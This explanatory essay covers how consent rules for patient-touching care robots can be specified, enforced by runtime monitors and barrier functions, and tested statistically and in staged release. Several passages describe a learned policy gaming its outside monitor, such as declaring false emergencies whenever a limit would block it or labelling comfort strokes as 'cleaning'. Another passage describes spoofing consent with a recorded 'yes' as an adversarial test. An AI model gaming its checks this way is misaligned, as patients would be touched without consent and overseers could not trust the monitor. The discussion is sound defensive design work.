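Google DeepMind combines the two approaches for physical safety in general. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before it acts, with separate low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

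Rules about touch could be divided by how easily the robot can detect that they apply. A refusal in the patient's file, a spoken "stop" and force above a set limit are easy to detect, and the rules about them have few exceptions, so a program outside the trained policy should enforce them. That program should also prevent the robot from asking the same question again and again. Interpreting a stiff shoulder or a hesitant "OK" takes judgment, so the policy should learn to do this in training. Training should also penalize the policy for every attempt the outside program blocks, so that it learns to stay within the limits instead of relying on the program to block it.

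The exceptions for a patient the robot is holding up and for one who is falling need as much care as the rules. Designers would have to write both exceptions into the outside program. If the policy determined what counts as an emergency, it could learn to classify a situation as one whenever a limit would otherwise block its action.

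## How anyone could check that the rules hold

A hospital that buys a care robot will want to know whether it stops washing a patient who says "stop". Engineers can prove that a program will move the robot's arm away once the software has registered a refusal, but not that the software will register every refusal or that a patient who said "yes" meant it. They have to test the robot with people to estimate how often it gets these wrong, and ruling out a rare mistake takes a great many tests.

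### Writing one rule precisely

A proof needs a rule without vague words. Suppose the robot touches person *h* on body area *b* for purpose *u* at time *t*. The rule requires the robot's records to contain a permission *g* that meets five conditions:

- person(*g*) = *h*
- *b* ∈ areas(*g*)
- *u* ∈ purposes(*g*)
- start(*g*) ≤ *t* < end(*g*)
- *t* ≤ withdrawn(*g*) + *d*

Here withdrawn(*g*) is the time at which the patient withdrew the permission, or infinity if they never did. The robot then has a time *d*, say one second, to move away. During that time it may not start a new contact or press harder. By the end of it, the hand must be at least 30 cm from the patient and must stay away until the patient gives a new permission.

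Without *d*, no robot could obey the rule, because its hand would still be on the patient's arm at the instant the patient says "stop". In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) looked for problems of this kind when they translated 146 safety requirements for a dressing-assistance robot into a formal notation. A consistency check found three requirements that no robot could satisfy together. One required the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command at once. The other two required it to use more than one kind of input before confirming a command if speech was incomplete or the room was noisy.

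For the translation, the team also had to replace words such as "timely" with numbers. An expert who had run dressing experiments chose 30 seconds for one requirement and five ticks of the program's clock for another. "Immediately", the most common timing word in the set, meant "at the same step of the program", although a physical arm always takes longer than that.

Testers should use separate equipment to time the one second from the moment the patient says "stop". The robot's own monitor can start counting only when the software recognizes the word, so a robot that took five seconds to recognize it could still pass its own check.

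Exceptions are harder to write than the rule. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a care robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. It then refuses, unless the user is highly distressed. Treating each "unless" as an "or" produces logical inconsistencies, so the exceptions need a fixed order. For touch, the rule might be that the robot retracts after a refusal unless it is holding the patient up, in which case it first lowers them to a safe surface.

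Some designers leave emergencies out of the rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets nine social and ethical rules for a humanoid in a rehabilitation center, but assigns severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary task software. That keeps the rules short, but in a robot that touches people, the learned policy would then determine what counts as an emergency.

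According to *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), building a compliant machine isn't feasible if developers can't find a stable combination of rules and abilities. A robot that can't hear or feel a refusal shouldn't touch people, even if its rule about withdrawing is well written.

### A monitor that enforces the rule

Ideally, engineers would prove that the learned policy itself never breaks the rule, but such a policy has far too many parameters for that to be practical at present. A runtime monitor is much smaller. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes monitoring as offering weaker guarantees but handling larger systems.

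Before each movement, the monitor predicts which part of which person the robot's hand will reach and searches the records for a permission that meets all five conditions. For example, a patient might have allowed the robot to clean their hands and forearms between 8:00 and 8:30.

| What the policy attempts | What the monitor does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe the left forearm at 8:10 | Allows it | All five conditions hold |
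| Wipe the face at 8:10 | Blocks it | Wrong body area |
| Stroke the forearm for comfort at 8:15 | Blocks it | Wrong purpose |
| Wipe the arm of the patient in the next bed | Blocks it | Wrong person |
| Start a five-second wipe two seconds before 8:30 | Blocks it | The permission would expire first |
| Keep wiping after the patient says "stop" | Moves the hand away within a second | The patient withdrew permission |

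The monitor has to run its check early because the arm can't stop instantly. If the hand moves at 25 cm per second and brakes at 1 m/s², it travels about 3 cm while braking, and another 2.5 cm if the monitor takes a tenth of a second to react. A check made 2 cm from the skin would come too late.

Purpose is the weakest of the five conditions, because the monitor would normally get the purpose from the policy. A policy that labeled every stroke "cleaning" could stroke a patient for comfort and still satisfy the condition. Designers can partly fix this by tying the label to something the sensors can detect, such as a damp cloth in the robot's hand and skin that it hasn't wiped yet.

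*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a robot safety monitor written in Lean, a language in which a computer can both run a program and check proofs about it. The monitor rates a situation as safe, warning, danger or emergency based on the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal. It then lets the robot continue, slows it, or orders a protective or emergency stop. Rashid proved that the robot continues unrestricted only when the rating is "safe", and that the monitor always picks the mildest response its policy permits. The proofs cover every possible input, not just the seven run in the case study.

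A similar proof for the permission rule looks feasible, since the monitor mostly compares entries in a record. But a proof can't show whether designers chose the right rule. Rashid's monitor always responds to an emergency with an emergency stop, which suits an assembly arm. The proof would be just as valid for a robot holding a patient up, where stopping could be the wrong response. The monitor also hasn't yet run on a physical robot or with live sensors.

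### Keeping speed and force within bounds

Blocking a movement is a crude way to limit speed or force, because slowing the arm slightly is often enough. A control barrier function does this. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. (This *h* has nothing to do with the person in the permission rule.) The controller may choose only movements for which

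d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. As *h* shrinks, the controller must let it fall more slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. A robot that starts within the limit therefore stays within it, provided that the engineers' model of its movement is accurate.

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, used this method on a real arm that took small objects, such as screws, from people's open palms. They had trained the arm's policy to touch gently, but in simulation it still exceeded their force limit of 50 N in 0.2% of runs. So they added a barrier that capped the kinetic energy of the gripper:

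*h* = *E*<sub>max</sub> − ½*mv*²

With *E*<sub>max</sub> at 0.30 joules and *m* at 0.93 kg, the speed limit is √(2 × 0.30 / 0.93), or about 0.8 m/s. If the policy commanded a higher speed, the barrier reduced it without changing the direction. In 360 trials with 12 people, the force on the palm always stayed below 10 N.

The energy cap alone doesn't guarantee a force below 50 N, although Mulkana and colleagues say it does. In the spring model behind the ISO limits, a 0.93 kg gripper moving at 0.8 m/s would hit a hand with about 130 N. The barrier guarantees the speed, but the low forces were probably due more to the trained policy and to the participants, who had been told to be careful and sometimes adjusted their hands to help.

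An energy cap can also make it harder for the robot to obey a refusal. If the arm's effective mass is 10 kg, a cap of 0.30 joules limits it to about 0.24 m/s in every direction. Moving 30 cm away then takes more than 1.2 seconds, which breaks the one-second rule. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) describes a cap that limits only the energy of movement towards the expected contact, so the arm can move away faster. In experiments on a real arm, this allowed about four times the peak speed of a cap on total energy. The robot has to know where people are, though, because the arm could swing quickly away from the patient and hit a visitor on the other side.

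A robot's arm can be hard for a patient to push away even when the force from its motors is capped. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026) describes a test in which a person pushed on the tool of an arm whose controller could apply at most 20 N. The controller stayed within its limit, but when the person pushed with 20 to 25 N, the tool moved only 5.4 mm before friction in the joints held it still.

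### A permission nobody gave

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate action safety (physical constraints) from decision safety (whether an action suits the situation). Barrier functions deal with action safety. The permission rule deals with part of decision safety, but only as far as the robot's records are accurate.

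Suppose a patient is dozing while someone at the next bed says "yes, go ahead" to a visitor. The robot's software attributes the words to the patient and records permission to wash the patient's arms. The monitor finds that all five conditions hold and lets the robot begin. The robot is now washing someone who never agreed to it, even though every proved property still holds and the log contains no violation.

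The chance that the robot touches an unwilling patient is at most the sum of three chances: that the monitor fails, that the record doesn't match what the patient said or did, and that the patient said yes without being willing. A proof about the monitor can make the first almost zero but doesn't change the other two.

A single error in the record can also lead to many unwanted touches. Suppose a robot asks 20 patients a day whether it may wash them, and for one question in 1,000 it records a "yes" that nobody gave. It would then record one false permission every 50 days on average. If a wash takes 30 strokes, each false permission can lead to 30 unwanted touches.

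Formal requirements may even allow such errors. Chakraborty and colleagues' source documents required the dressing robot to detect possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy". The team turned this into a probability of at least 0.9, so a robot that missed one possible collision in ten could comply.

Checking is difficult partly because monitors usually work with true-or-false statements, such as "the patient pulled away", which other software has to extract from camera images. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how closely the robot's observations resemble reference examples, and calibrating how close counts as a match. This may reduce errors, but the calibration still depends on a sample.

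### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the robot makes an unwanted touch with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

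| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for one robot at 250 touches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Just over a day |
| 1 in 250 | 748 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 33 years |

If a single unwanted touch occurs, the number of trials needed for the 1-in-10,000 target rises from 30,000 to about 47,000. Retraining the policy also weakens the evidence, because the earlier trials tested a different policy. A manufacturer that updates its robots every month might never finish the four-month test on any version, unless it tested many robots at once.

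The times in the table are also optimistic, because touches on the same patient aren't independent. If a patient doesn't want a wash, all 30 strokes are unwanted. In the worst case, 30,000 strokes without a failure count as only 1,000 washes without one, which rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 330 washes. If the robot gave those washes to just 50 patients, it might still upset up to 6% of patients like them.

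The same problem affects Mulkana and colleagues' experiment. If all 360 trials were independent, they would put the chance of exceeding 10 N at no more than about 0.8%. But if the force depends on how each person holds their hand, the experiment has only 12 independent cases and can't rule out exceeding 10 N with as many as 22% of people.

In the Cody experiment, all 56 participants let the robot touch them a second time, which suggests a refusal rate of at most about 5%, but only among people who volunteer for an experiment with a robot. If one person in 20 in the wider population would refuse, a random sample of 56 would have about a 6% chance of including none of them, and a sample of volunteers would probably be more likely to miss them.

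The definition of a failure matters even more. None of the 56 participants in the Cody trials refused the touch, but 11 said they would have preferred no touch. That is a failure rate of about 20% on the measure closer to consent. If private interviews revealed only half of the unwanted touches, testers would need about 60,000 clean trials instead of 30,000 to reach the 1-in-10,000 target.

### Simulated people and silent trials

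Simulation can provide many trials without risk to anyone. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) uses a simulated body with soft tissue and joints that move passively when the robot pushes them. It scores both whether the contact was physically sound and whether the robot finished the task. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes a similar approach in surgical robotics, which uses digital replicas to test how a robot copes with unfamiliar situations.

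Simulation is good for finding faults in the monitor. Engineers can have a simulated patient say "stop" at every point in a wash, or cut off a sensor just as the robot's hand reaches the patient. But simulation can't show how many real patients are willing to be touched, because a designer has to decide how the simulated ones behave. If the designer assumes that unwilling people pull away, a robot that ignores quiet reluctance will score perfectly.

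Physical results may not transfer exactly either. Mulkana and colleagues trained their policy on a flat plate that stood in for a hand. On the real arm, only half of the test movements ended within 1 cm of the target. If a robot misses a permitted forearm by a few centimeters, it can touch an elbow that the patient didn't want touched.

In a silent trial, the robot decides what it would do but doesn't act, and its arm stays off. Its cameras and microphones monitor a nurse giving a bed bath, and its software records at each moment whether it would touch, ask, offer or hold back. Afterwards, an interviewer who doesn't know what the software chose asks the patient which touches they wanted and when they would have liked to be asked first. This tests the robot's decisions on real patients, including reluctant ones, without its errors harming anyone.

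Interviewers should ask whether the patient would have accepted each touch from a robot as well as from the nurse. The results would still need careful reading, because patients might behave differently once a robot's arm was moving towards them. Recording someone's bath is itself intrusive, so patients should have to agree to the cameras separately and be able to have the footage deleted.

### Releasing the robot in stages

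In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that a clinical robot's freedom to act should depend on how well people can recover from its failures, as well as on its competence. They ask whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or treat its effects, and keep its consequences small. They propose increasing levels of authority and apply them to a robot that repositions patients. If the robot fails the recovery criteria, the hospital should restrict it, have it redesigned or refuse to authorize it. They acknowledge that the proposal is conceptual and that nobody has yet tested it in practice.

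By their criteria, affective touch can fail in ways that staff may never detect and nobody can undo. An unwanted pat on the hand has limited physical consequences, and the robot can stop at once, but the patient may say nothing about it. A rough grip that leaves a bruise is more harmful but easier to notice. Showing that a robot can wash arms safely is therefore not enough to justify letting it comfort people.

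A hospital could start with silent trials and then let the robot offer touch, since a patient who ignores an offer normally isn't touched. Next, the robot could wash the hands and forearms of patients who had agreed to it, with a nurse within reach. It would work without a nurse beside it only after that. Before each stage, the hospital should decide how many patients it needs and what result would send the robot back a stage. Otherwise, staff who have grown used to the robot will be tempted to explain away its failures.

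Staged release limits how many people a fault can affect before someone notices it. It is less useful for predicting how the next stage will go, because both the touches and the patients change. Staff will naturally choose calm, talkative patients first, and a robot that does well with them may do badly with someone who has dementia.

### Complaints and incident records

Once a robot is in regular use, it will touch people far more often than it could in any trial, but the hospital then has to rely on people to report problems, and many won't. If one unwanted touch in 20 leads to a complaint, 30,000 touches without a complaint rule out only failure rates above 1 in 500, rather than the 1 in 10,000 they would if every unwanted touch were reported. Complaints are better for discovering unexpected kinds of failure than for estimating how often failures happen.

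Hospitals can improve the estimate by asking a random sample of patients, in private, whether the robot touched them when they didn't want it. They can also count near misses. If the monitor blocks 40 attempts a week by the robot to touch unwilling patients, the robot's policy needs retraining even though the robot touched none of them.

To investigate a complaint, staff need to know which permission the monitor relied on, what the robot heard and saw before it recorded that permission, which software version was running, and whether a remote operator was in control. Liu and Liu call for forensic records proportionate to the risk, so that hospitals can learn from failures and assign responsibility fairly. A log entry of only "permission valid" isn't enough, because that judgment may be the error under investigation. Keeping every recording forever would be too intrusive, so a hospital might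 delete most footage after a few weeks unless someone complains.

### Testing with people who dislike touch

People who dislike touch tend to be missing from tests, as they are from training data. Leaving them out spares them unwanted touch in the laboratory, but puts them at risk of it later, when their ward starts using a robot that nobody has tested on people like them.

Unwanted touch is nearly impossible to test directly. If participants know that the robot may touch them against their wishes and agree to take part, they have at least partly consented. If they don't know, the researchers are subjecting them to the kind of touch the rules are meant to prevent. The Cody experiment came close to the second case, because nobody had told its participants to expect a touch. That was arguably acceptable with students who could leave, but it would be very hard to justify with someone who finds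 touch frightening.

Testers can learn most of what they need to know without the robot touching anyone. They can ask touch-averse people to refuse in whatever way comes naturally, while a physical stop keeps the robot's hand well out of reach. They then check whether the robot tries to continue. If 300 different people each refuse once and the robot never tries to continue, its failure rate with people like them is probably below 1%. Participants could also control the robot's approach in virtual reality, or watch it reach for a dummy's arm and say when they would have wanted it to stop.

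Even an approaching hand can distress some people, so participants need a stop button they have tried beforehand, and full payment if they leave early. Patients who can't consent to research need stronger protection, and silent trials during care they already receive would usually be better for them. According to the IEEE P3108 Working Group's *Subgroup 05*, engineers are preparing a recommended practice for human studies in human-robot interaction.

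### Who checks now

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's institute for occupational safety. The European Parliament's summary lists six higher-risk categories that an independent body must assess, one of which is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The rule also covers machinery with such safety systems built in, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

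It's unclear how far this reaches, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" (Intertek, 2025). The term might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also those that finished learning beforehand. On the narrow reading, a robot that adjusts its force limits to each patient's complaints could need an independent assessment, while one with a fixed policy might not.

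On either reading, the rule applies to safety functions. An assessor might reasonably decide that force-limiting software is a safety function and that consent-recognition software isn't.

Standards for interaction are at an earlier stage. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) covers classification, stability and human-robot interaction, according to The Robot Report. Prather, who led the group, describes the study in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* as a roadmap for later standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a Chinese draft plan calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028 and includes ethical requirements.

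HRI4Humanoids is the group whose work is closest to the permission rule. It wants to standardize terms and technical specifications for seven kinds of social behavior, including touch, personal space, gaze and timing. In *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, the group asks experts for the basic information it needs to begin. It defines its touch category as nonverbal communication, which fits a pat on the shoulder better than a bed bath. Unless the group widens that definition, washing could be left out of both its standards and those on force.

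*Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots: from cyber-physical risk to safe clinical implementation*, a paper in *npj Health Systems*, sets out six safety gates and calls for safety checks throughout a robot's life. Nandi (2026) reports on it in *Six Safety Gates for the Next AI-Powered Healthcare Robots*. The paper treats encryption, access controls and activity logs as a minimum. It acknowledges that robots with much clinical independence aren't yet in routine use. Its clearest example is a robot that performed part of a gallbladder operation on eight organs from pigs. Even if all eight results were flawless, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 30%.

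The paper also recommends that testers try to trick a robot with misleading text, images and sound. If the robot asks before it touches, testers could play a recording of someone saying "yes" beside a silent patient and see whether the robot starts washing the patient.
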